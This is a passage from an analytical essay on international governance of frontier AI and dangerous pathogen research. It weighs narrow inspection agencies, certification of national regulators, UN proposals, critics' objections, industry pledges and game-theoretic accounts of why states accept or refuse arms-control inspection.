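The hardest choice in the plan is whether to include China. Belfield sees the value of including every state where companies develop frontier AI, since each would have less reason to fear that another was cutting corners. But he expects that hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage will prevent this, so he thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. Such an agency could raise standards among its members, but it would do much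 less to slow a race with China, because neither side could use it to check on the other.

### Certifying governments instead of laboratories

An international body could also inspect national regulators and leave the laboratories to them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or projects. It would examine a country's system for regulating AI and decide whether that system met international standards.

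Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to obtain the certificate. Under the scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, members could ban imports of any goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export specialised AI hardware to that country. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to obtain a certificate, in which case each new member would make it more costly for the rest to stay out.

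The proposal borrows from the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The task force can put strong pressure on governments without inspecting banks. It reviews national laws and their enforcement, and publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky, so governments often change their laws to get off the list. An appeal in Fortune (2026) still drew on this comparison, urging governments to coordinate on AI as they had on terrorist financing, where it said their mechanisms had held "imperfectly but consequentially".

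Certification is cheaper and less intrusive than inspection. A government that would never admit foreigners to a data centre might let them interview its regulator. But the certifying body learns about laboratories only second-hand, so a regulator with good laws but too few staff, or one too friendly with its largest companies, might pass the review while dangerous work continued.

Import bans would also become harder to apply as AI spread through ordinary business. Customs officials would have to find out which AI systems each supplier had used and where those systems came from. If the United States or China were uncertified, a ban on goods made with its AI could cover products from almost anywhere, and most governments would not enforce it because it would do their own countries too much harm. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a certified country could still run a military programme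 that no outsider had reviewed.

Belfield notes that certifying countries and monitoring projects are points on a spectrum. An agency could begin by reviewing regulators and later visit a sample of data centres to check whether the regulators' reports were true.

### Proposals for a UN role

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, wants the United Nations to have its own technical staff. In PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), he complains that the UN studies how AI affects people but has no role where companies build, test and release it. No multilateral body has staff who can examine a laboratory's work. His example is the most capable model from Anthropic, a Californian developer. The US government recently used an export-control order to take the model offline for everyone, then two weeks later let about a hundred institutions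 use it, all of them American. Both decisions were made in Washington, though the model could affect people everywhere.

Accascina would start with a small permanent evaluation unit, assembled from existing UN bodies such as its International Computing Center. Companies would extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes to this unit, so that the other 191 UN members could have the same assurance. He thinks companies would benefit too, because an international evaluation would give them a credential to show foreign customers and might spare them a different set of tests in every country.

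Because the unit would depend on consent, it would be easy to start but weak, since a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Accascina answers doubts that the great powers would agree to an agency by citing the history of the IAEA. In 1953 an agreement between Washington and Moscow looked impossible, and four years later the agency existed. But the agency they founded mainly inspected other countries. Even today the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the inspections it requires of its other members. An AI agency would have to begin in the United States and China, where most of the frontier laboratories are, and the IAEA is a weak precedent for inspecting the great powers themselves.

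Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018, draw on a wider set of precedents in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson had earlier rejected the voluntary approach on which Accascina would build. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, she said in a statement for The Elders, a group of former statesmen and women, that safety could not rest on agreements between corporations and a few countries. She wanted the whole world to agree on binding rules.

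Üzümcü's career illustrates both sides of the argument. While he led the chemical weapons organisation, it oversaw the removal and destruction of Syria's large declared stockpile during a civil war. Syrian forces later used chemical weapons again, because the government had kept or rebuilt the means to do so.

Similar proposals differ mainly in how soon they would bring in the great powers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes one from 2025 under which the United States and China would begin talks immediately and help set up a UN-convened agency by 2028. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged the countries involved in AI and its supply chains to agree on clear boundaries, and called for independent verification (Kumari, *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity*). Those countries are far fewer than the UN's 193 members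 and might agree sooner.

### What the narrow design gives up

Steinbruner's group set six requirements for an effective system. A narrow agency does not meet the two on coverage or much of the one on legal authority.

| Requirement | What a narrow agency offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation in every country | Only states that consent take part | Given up |
| Application to all relevant scientists | Inspectors visit a few large sites; military work may stay outside | Given up |
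| Adequate finance | A short list of sites costs less to inspect, but members must still pay | Easier |
| Efficient organisation | National regulators and institutes do most of the work | Easier |
| Appropriate legal authority | Inspectors may check agreed sites but cannot license or halt research | Mostly given up |
| Provisions against misuse | The agency has little power to abuse, though it could still leak secrets | Easier |

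Lost coverage matters more for some dangers than for others. Partial coverage still helps prevent laboratory accidents. If inspectors find a faulty air filter in one country, they make an outbreak less likely, even if another country has refused them entry. Partial coverage is much less useful in a race between rivals, because a government that fears falling behind gains little reassurance from inspections of its allies.

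### Small sites, secret sites and the argument from growth

Supporters of a strong authority object that a narrow agency would miss small and secret work. For AI, how much it would miss depends on the computing threshold. Belfield's plan builds on rules that applied to training runs above about 10²⁶ operations, and he expected the figure to rise so that it would affect only a few systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about one twenty-fifth of that amount, which is over the limit in their draft treaty, but Belfield's agency might never have learned of it. Belfield accepts that his plan would make much less sense if developers found ways to train powerful systems with far less computing or across many sites.

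Under the draft treaty, if inspectors cannot confirm that chips are not being used for prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and someone must keep checking that they stay off. A narrow agency would instead report its doubts to governments, which might then withhold further chips or do nothing.

Secrecy is a more general problem, because an agency built on consent depends on what governments choose to show it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes this point about the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but is voluntary, so the states that cause most concern can decline it. Inspectors of AI research would often have less evidence to work with than nuclear inspectors, who can count and measure physical things such as centrifuges and traces of uranium.

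Defenders of the narrow agency reply that it could expand once it exists. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while they checked the material it had declared. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol. The IAEA has 178 member states, by Belfield's count, and it increasingly supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

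One good reason to start small is that governments could enlarge the agency later. If Bostrom is right that they will accept much stronger controls only after a shock, an existing agency would let them act while they were still frightened, because it would already have trained inspectors, tested procedures and members used to inspections.

The nuclear record is less reassuring about speed. Forty years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the Additional Protocol, and the decisive steps required a new treaty and the discovery of a secret weapons programme. Weak arrangements also do not always grow stronger. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate after half a century. Accascina warns that once governments have settled into private arrangements with AI companies, they will find it easier to extend those than to build a multilateral one. If a UN unit depended on the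 companies' goodwill, governments might likewise keep it for decades because it already existed.

A founding treaty can make growth easier by letting members change technical limits without renegotiating the treaty. In 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention placed the Novichok nerve agents, which attackers had used in the English city of Salisbury the year before, under the convention's strictest controls. The change bound every party without new ratification. An AI agency could lower its computing threshold in the same way, provided that its largest members did not leave in response.

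## The case against a world body, and the alternatives its critics prefer

Some critics think governments could never build a world authority over research. Others would oppose one even if every government wanted it, because they think it would be more dangerous than the research it controlled. A change in politics or technology could make such a body feasible, but it would not reassure critics who fear how the body would use its power.

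Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that control of AI through a global regulator is "both unwise and unlikely to work".

### The lessons of arms control

Thierer asks who would set up, fund and run a surveillance system like the one Bostrom imagined. He doubts that the United Nations could persuade every national leader to give it real-time access to their country's science, or that its equipment could reach every place where risky work might happen.

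Thierer expects governments to cheat even after joining a world body. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq ignored the convention too. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Early in 2023 the IAEA reported that ten drums holding about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing in Libya. Thierer writes that if physical materials are this hard to control, it is hard to imagine that algorithms would be easier.

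These cases support his argument less than he claims. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so Soviet cheating shows what a government can do when nobody is checking. IAEA inspectors discovered the Libyan loss when they went to check the drums, and they accounted for most of the uranium within weeks.

Thierer's argument about cost is better. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 when he wrote, but nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to treaties and how much to the enormous expense of making such weapons. Software, by contrast, can be copied for almost nothing. He adds that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. That is still true of much of it, but the largest training runs need data centres costing billions of dollars. The finished model, though, is a file that anyone with a copy can run on far less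 equipment. An authority would therefore find it much easier to monitor the training of a powerful model than to stop the model from spreading afterwards.

Thierer also doubts that governments want to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On the same day the British government announced an AI policy meant to "turbocharge growth". Thierer expects countries to refuse to ban military AI, as more than 30, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to ban landmines in 1997. In February 2023 more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, did endorse a statement on military AI, but it warned against adopting the technology too late as well as too early.

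As Thierer says, a government that gave up a weapon while its enemies kept developing it would trade one grave danger for another. This is a good reason to expect that no great power will stop alone, but it is much weaker evidence about whether rivals would stop together if each could check on the other.

### Drug laws, tax laws and a Russian view of verification

The British cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, takes the dangers of biotechnology as seriously as Bostrom does but despairs of enforcing rules against them. In the New Statesman (2020), he recalled that in 2011 two research groups, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, had found it surprisingly easy to make H5N1 bird flu more virulent and more transmissible. In 2018 scientists reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch. Such work uses small, dual-use equipment, whereas a nuclear weapon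 needs conspicuous special-purpose facilities. Rees concluded that governments could no more enforce biotechnology rules worldwide than they can enforce drug or tax laws. He repeats the comparison in the University of Bath's *The World in 2050 and Beyond*, where he warns that the global village "will have its village idiots and they'll have global range" and notes that biohacking has become a hobby and a competitive game.

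Drug and tax laws are a more mixed precedent than Rees suggests. Under the UN drug conventions, an international board already reviews each country's estimate of how much morphine and similar medicine it needs. The board has had far more success with this legal trade than anyone has had with illegal production. A research authority could likewise expect to oversee lawful laboratories well and hidden ones poorly. That would still be very useful to the Maryland group, whose main concern was mistakes in lawful laboratories. The comparison with illegal drugs is also limited, because they have millions of paying customers and a secret smallpox laboratory has none.

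On the other hand, a tax office that collects nine-tenths of what people owe is doing well, while an authority that missed one pathogen in ten might fail completely. Rees's comparison is therefore a strong argument against promises of complete prevention, but a weak one against the more modest claim that enforcement would reduce the number of dangerous projects.

Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (5 October 2026), he said that calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable, but that their supporters had to explain how to verify one, which he considered technically almost impossible. The most advanced work may be secret. The technology has many users, often serves both civilian and military purposes,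 spreads quickly, and can be built into many other systems. He also thought the Pentagon's attitude would matter a great deal, since American officers understand how difficult AI is to control.

Most of Kozyulin's reasons concern the use of AI after its release. They are convincing arguments against a general ban on AI and against any plan to inspect everyone who uses it. Someone who wanted to inspect only the largest data centres could accept nearly all of these reasons, but not the one about secrecy.

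### Reasons not to want one

Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University in Virginia, argues in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018) that many people favour global governance as the answer to global threats for little reason beyond the shared word "global". The threats he lists include nuclear war, climate change, runaway experiments, volcanoes, asteroids and extraterrestrials, and he sees no reason why one kind of institution should suit them all.

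Lerner's title refers to the story in Genesis in which people build a tower to the heavens and God stops them by dividing their language. He takes the story as a hint that division is good for people. Separate states can compete, serve as backups for one another and answer to their own citizens. He thinks a single world sovereign that had modern technology and was convinced it was saving mankind would threaten humanity's future more than separate states do.

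Lerner is right that the threats differ, but the differences don't all support his conclusion. One competent space agency could deflect an asteroid for everyone, and a second agency with its own rocket would make everyone safer. NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 without a world authority. But each additional laboratory doing dangerous pathogen research is another place where an accident can happen, and the least careful laboratory may determine how safe everyone is. Considering threats one at a time therefore undermines the case for a general world government but still allows for an authority over a few kinds of research.

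Bostrom concedes much of what critics say about tyranny. He writes that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide from an intolerant majority. People who think that everything they say is on the record may become guarded and conventional. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because the rulers could forbid the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. Even without being captured, a world government might become sluggish and drift away from the public interest because it would be so remote from the people it governed. Bostrom also lists possible benefits, such as less crime and fewer wars, and does not say which side outweighs the other.

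Critics worry about totalitarianism. Thierer quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok's remark that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk". Sundaram observes that totalitarian governments have long justified surveillance as protection, and fears that awareness of catastrophic risks could lead people to accept surveillance without seeing what they were giving up.

How far this applies to a research authority depends on its powers. A body that licensed pathogen projects would have no army and could not read everyone's messages. Its members could still abuse it in smaller ways, for instance by refusing licences to hold back a rival's vaccine industry. The danger is greater under the AI treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, since the American and Chinese governments would control most other countries' access to advanced chips. Other countries would also have to trust those two governments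 to obey the limits themselves.

Even an honest authority would cause a loss of diversity. When the United States prohibited certain genetic engineering experiments in 1976, scientists in other countries were free to make their own decisions, and experience gained anywhere could help show whether the ban was necessary. If a world authority prohibited safe and useful work by mistake, no laboratory could lawfully do the experiment that would reveal the mistake. Any such body would need a way to reconsider its decisions, perhaps by letting a few closely watched sites test whether a restriction was still justified.

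### The cost to open science

Thierer argues that the same basic science serves good and bad purposes, so inspectors would have to follow all of a scientist's work in real time and judge its possible uses. Researchers who feared losing trade secrets or getting into trouble with distant officials might avoid useful projects, including ones that would make the world safer.

But national governments restrict science too. In 2002 the Pentagon circulated a draft directive that would have had officials review some of the research it funded before publication, but withdrew it after scientists objected. Steinbruner and colleagues thought such controls could stop researchers from checking and building on one another's results, while laboratories abroad could still publish the same findings. They thought common rules would at least keep scientists in careful countries from falling behind those in careless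 ones.

How much harm the rules would do depends on how much research they cover. The Maryland design would not have covered nearly all American microbiology, so it was very unlikely to end open science. A ban on research into better AI training methods would affect much more work, because the same methods also make ordinary, harmless systems cheaper.

### Protection against the authority itself

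The Maryland group expected misuse of the authority's powers to be harder to prevent than cheating by scientists. Inspectors can look for scientists who break the rules, but someone else has to watch the inspectors, and the people best placed to do that often run the authority.

Steinbruner and colleagues wanted to disperse power through a "bottom-up" system that scientists, rather than politicians, would mostly design and operate. Local record-keeping, open-source software and appeals to national courts would limit what the central authority could do.

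These arrangements would make it difficult for one official to spy on laboratories, but they would do less to stop a majority of members from using the rules against a minority. Putting scientists in charge also creates a conflict of interest, because they would review projects much like their own and might be too lenient or might obstruct competitors.

Steinbruner and colleagues admitted that they had very little precedent, and that societies might decide to accept weaker protection, at least at first. They asked only that societies make this choice deliberately and not through "inertia or neglect". The critics' alternatives should also be judged by whether they are deliberate choices.

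### National regulation

Lerner prefers national governments because citizens can see who is responsible and, in a democracy, remove them. States also have the courts, police and budgets that an international body would lack. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress made it a crime to possess dangerous biological agents without a peaceful purpose. A May 2002 law required anyone who held a listed pathogen to register with the government and ordered background checks on people with access. The government did this within months, far faster than diplomats could have negotiated a treaty.

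The rules came quickly but were incomplete. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York built an infectious poliovirus from published genetic information and DNA they had bought by mail. Steinbruner and colleagues pointed out that a list of controlled microbes could not prevent this, since nobody needed a sample of the virus. A list also could not cover an experiment that turned a fairly harmless microbe into a deadly one. The older American guidelines on genetic engineering covered such work better, but they bound only institutions that took money from the National Institutes of Health, although many private companies were thought to follow them voluntarily.

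No national law could reach most of the world's research. In 2002, authors from at least 100 countries other than the United States submitted manuscripts to the American Society for Microbiology's journals.

American oversight of AI is newer and weaker. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models about a month before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, released a coalition letter urging Trump to publish the voluntary framework for these reviews, which the government had kept confidential. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders,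 especially other governments, to judge the reviews' value. The reviews also come late for anyone worried about the research itself, because by then the company has trained the model and may have been using it internally for months.

### Scientists governing themselves

Sundaram argues that leaving science alone and imposing control from above are not the only options. She notes that a market would be useless against extinction, since no insurer could pay out afterwards. But she thinks people who look only for a regulator overlook how training, professional norms and laboratory culture already steer research.

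The best-known case began in 1973, when biologists reported that they could combine DNA from different organisms and make it multiply in bacteria. Although nobody had been harmed and the danger seemed remote, Paul Berg of Stanford University and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they could discuss the risks. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met for three days at Asilomar in California. They agreed to contain each experiment as strictly as its estimated risk required, and to defer some experiments. Their recommendations formed the basis for much of the later regulation in America and elsewhere.

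Asilomar shows that scientists can stop research voluntarily, and faster than governments could make them. But they may neglect other people's interests. Only one bioethicist took part in the conference, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Some critics suspected that the biologists were acting mainly to prevent stricter rules from outside.

Sundaram interviewed members of community biology laboratories, where people do experiments outside universities and companies, and found self-governance there too. Many of these laboratories screen applicants, require people to work in pairs or groups, and make members accept a code of ethics. In 2020 leaders of several laboratories worked with safety experts on a biosafety handbook. That year a leading AI research conference began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Journals can also change or withhold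 papers whose potential harm outweighs their benefits, an approach that a group of 30 editors and scientists supported in 2003.

All of this depends on people wanting to belong to the scientific community. Someone who works alone in a garage need not join a laboratory with a code of ethics, and a scientist in a secret military programme does not submit papers for publication. Junior researchers may not be free to object either. Sundaram says a doctoral student usually depends on a supervisor for money, equipment and the choice of topic. She also asks how far scientists can govern themselves under a regime that insists on a particular technology.

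Conditions have also changed since 1975, and a voluntary halt is harder now that companies could lose products by observing it. Times Higher Education's *Watching the doomsday clock together* notes that researchers followed the Asilomar guidelines, but that biology is now far more global and competitive and faces commercial pressure. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Rees recalled that there was no biotech industry forty years earlier.

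Steinbruner and colleagues concluded that voluntary proposals from scientific societies could not provide robust global protection on their own. Sundaram would partly agree, since she wants an almost federated system in which formal law works alongside education, professional bodies and laboratory habits.

### Company promises and the White House accord

AI companies have recently offered more access than most governments have asked for. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to bringing in the evaluators without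 waiting for anyone else, and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could have almost continuous access, and might see dangerous work while there was still time to stop it. But the evaluator would need the company's permission to be there, and a company under pressure from investors or rivals could restrict the terms of access. Amodei presented the idea as part of a plan that also included global cooperation, not as a substitute for international action.

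On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

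Supporters can fairly say that the accord covered most of the leading American developers with a handful of signatures in one afternoon. But it leaves out every Chinese developer and any American start-up that did not sign. It also does not cover biology, where six executives could not speak for the field because the work is spread over many universities and government laboratories.

### Standards and deals among a few powers

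Thierer prefers constant discussion among governments, companies and professional bodies, leading to informal standards. His model is the internet, whose engineers never had a world regulator. They worked by what they called "running code and rough consensus", continually adjusting technical rules that most of them could accept.

A difference in incentives weakens the comparison. An internet company gains by following the common standard, because otherwise its equipment can't communicate with anyone else's. But an AI company may gain by ignoring a safety standard, because it can release products sooner than competitors that follow it. Informal standards work best where breaking them brings no advantage, which isn't true of the research that most worries Bostrom.

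For those cases, Thierer expects leading powers to act alone or in small coalitions. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line to reduce the risk of war by misunderstanding, and he thinks AI may need something similar. Governments can also restrict exports of particular technologies to hostile states. He would keep these controls narrow because broad ones could drive companies and researchers abroad, and buyers would look for other sellers.

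Small groups of countries can agree more quickly than all 193, and a deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development. The two governments took a small step in September 2026 by agreeing to open a channel for AI incidents. But a deal between them would do little about pathogen research elsewhere, and other countries would have no say in rules that affected them.

If talks failed, a powerful state might turn to sabotage. Thierer's example is Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment and was probably made by the United States and Israel. It also infected computers outside Iran, and by early 2023 inspectors had reportedly found traces of nearly weapons-grade uranium in Iran. He fears that governments will use the operation as a model for stopping AI projects, and that an attack could start a wider conflict. An inspection agency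 looks less intrusive when compared with secret attacks on other countries' laboratories.

### What the American government has said

The United States' objections to global AI governance matter more than any scholar's, because the country could keep most of the leading laboratories out of a world authority. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House complained that too many international bodies had favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It also accused them of promoting cultural agendas contrary to American values, and of letting Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

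Some of these complaints are about how existing bodies behave, and a well-designed agency might avoid them. An agency that only counted chips and checked declared training runs, for example, would have no cultural agenda. Better design would not resolve Kratsios's objection, because any authority able to license or halt AI research would exercise the centralised control he rejected. But his objection does not extend to every dangerous technology. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system.

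The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, maintained the same position on AI. In it, Trump made it American policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and spoke of enhancing "our global AI dominance". A government with that aim has little reason to accept equal limits unless it comes to fear the technology, or a rival's progress, more than it values its lead.

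By the end of September the administration had shifted its position somewhat, endorsing external auditors and agreeing to discuss AI with China. But around the time he signed the accord, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The auditors would be accountable under an American arrangement that companies had joined voluntarily, and Washington had still not offered to admit international inspectors to American AI laboratories.

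## Why states accept or refuse inspection

A government may refuse inspection because it plans to cheat, or because inspectors would see unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, base their theory of consent on the second reason. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to limits could often reach the same bargains for less. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a government can remove that fear by giving its rival enough access, so Coe and Vaynman ask why governments so often refuse to.

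### Two limits on monitoring

In one model, a state (the host) could secretly build a new weapon, and a rival wants to prevent it. In each round, the rival either offers terms for settling their disputes or does something costly, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. The host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in the weapon, though the investment may not succeed in that round. Under a deal, the host stays unarmed and the rival rewards it with better terms, which end if the rival detects cheating.

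The deal lasts only if the monitoring meets two requirements. It must make detecting cheating likely enough that the host would rather comply, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal little enough that the rival would gain more by keeping its word than by attacking or arming, which they call the security requirement. If the first requirement needs more openness than the second allows, no deal is possible.

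This example uses invented numbers and simplifies many rounds into a single decision. Suppose the host would gain 30 points from a successful secret programme and lose 20 if it were caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, the host expects to gain 30(1 − *p*) and lose 20*p*, so it has no net gain to expect from cheating once *p* reaches 60 per cent. The rival's satellites and spies already give it a 20 per cent chance of detecting the programme, and each inspection in a year adds 10 percentage points. The rival therefore needs at least four inspections a year to remove the host's expected gain.

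Keeping the deal is worth 20 points to the rival. Breaking it would be worth 11 points without any inspections, but each inspection reveals weaknesses that add 1.5 points to that value. With six inspections, breaking the deal would also be worth 20 points (11 + 6 × 1.5), and a seventh would make breaking the deal the better choice. The two governments can therefore agree on four, five or six inspections.

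Now suppose that each inspection reveals twice as much, adding 3 points instead of 1.5 to the value the rival would get from breaking its word. The rival still needs four inspections, because with only three the host would gain by cheating. But the host can safely allow only three, because a fourth would make breaking the deal worth 23 points to the rival (11 + 4 × 3), more than keeping it. The deal fails even though keeping it could have spared both governments an arms race or a war.

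If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the host could accept as many as the rival wanted. Even if successful cheating were worth 300 points, the rival would need only a 94 per cent chance of detection, which eight inspections would provide. Coe and Vaynman prove more generally that, without the trade-off between transparency and security, some deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. Continuous access may therefore be more than an agreement needs, and demanding it could prevent the agreement.

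### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

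Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections because its Admiralty feared that inspectors would find some stocks of war material dangerously low, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

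The United States and the Soviet Union later avoided this problem for intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but policymakers in Washington eventually decided they could not accept such inspections themselves. After talks resumed in 1985, the Americans asked for intrusive inspections at only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

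Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused, because they chose the cases for their variety and other causes were at work in all three.

Officials may also exaggerate the danger of inspections. Soviet political leaders came to believe that their generals were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and this helped them accept the treaty. Some refusals that look permanent may therefore end when a government re-examines what it is protecting.

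### Why dual-use technology makes agreement harder

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applies the theory to dual-use technology. Vaynman and Volpe point out that almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, including the weapons governments have managed to limit, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments fail to limit others. They separate two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it.

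Both properties change the numbers in the example. When military and civilian work look alike, each inspection adds less to the chance of detection. If it added 5 percentage points instead of 10, the rival would need eight inspections, and with that many, breaking the deal would be worth 23 points and keeping it only 20. When a technology is used everywhere, each inspection reveals more about other things, as in the case where the host could allow only three.

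Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970 |

They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have strengthened the convention.

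States could accept nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so governments needed intrusive inspections. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage in nuclear technology, but they raised no security concern beyond the civil nuclear programme. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

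A technology can also change category. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and sites to launch satellites and test missiles, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed after the Soviet Union rejected inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch sites. Coe and Vaynman credit better reconnaissance satellites for the agreement that followed. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, though both changes probably helped.

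Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as such a weapon, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

AI was not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military and civilian AI systems will look alike, and that governments will refuse to expose AI to inspection because so many other systems will depend on it. They suggest regulating what governments do with AI instead of what they possess, but that would come too late if developing AI could itself be catastrophic. Their prediction rests on few earlier failures, since only five technologies fell into the dead zone.

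### A pathogen laboratory and a data centre

A research authority could avoid part of the dual-use problem by restricting certain work whatever its purpose. It would then not have to judge, as arms inspectors do, whether that work was military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility between the wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made secret tank-building easier to spot, but they would have lost cars and lorries too. Society gives up far less than that by restricting all work with smallpox, but it would give up much more by stopping the largest AI training runs, because many of the resulting systems would be useful.

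Under the Maryland group's rules, an inspector would not have to decide whether a vaccine-resistant strain was meant for a weapon, because making one without a licence would be prohibited. The inspector would still have to find it, and a vial is easy to move before a visit. The secrets at risk depend on who owns the laboratory. A university may have few that matter to national security. A company has production methods to protect, while a military laboratory's records may show which diseases the country cannot protect its soldiers against. The depletion of the British Admiralty's stocks was the same kind of secret. Governments are therefore likely to admit inspectors to public health laboratories long before military ones.

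A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors would struggle to tell what it is being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. The building may also serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies. The greatest risk to the host is that an inspector might steal the model itself. Unlike a battleship, a model can be copied, and a copy could give a rival much of the original's value at once.

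Inspectors can enforce a limit on computing without seeing the model, though. They only need to know roughly how much computing took place and whether it was training. These are narrow questions, like whether a missile is of the banned type, and Belfield has proposed cryptographic checks to answer them without revealing anything else. If such checks work, they would considerably weaken Vaynman and Volpe's prediction.

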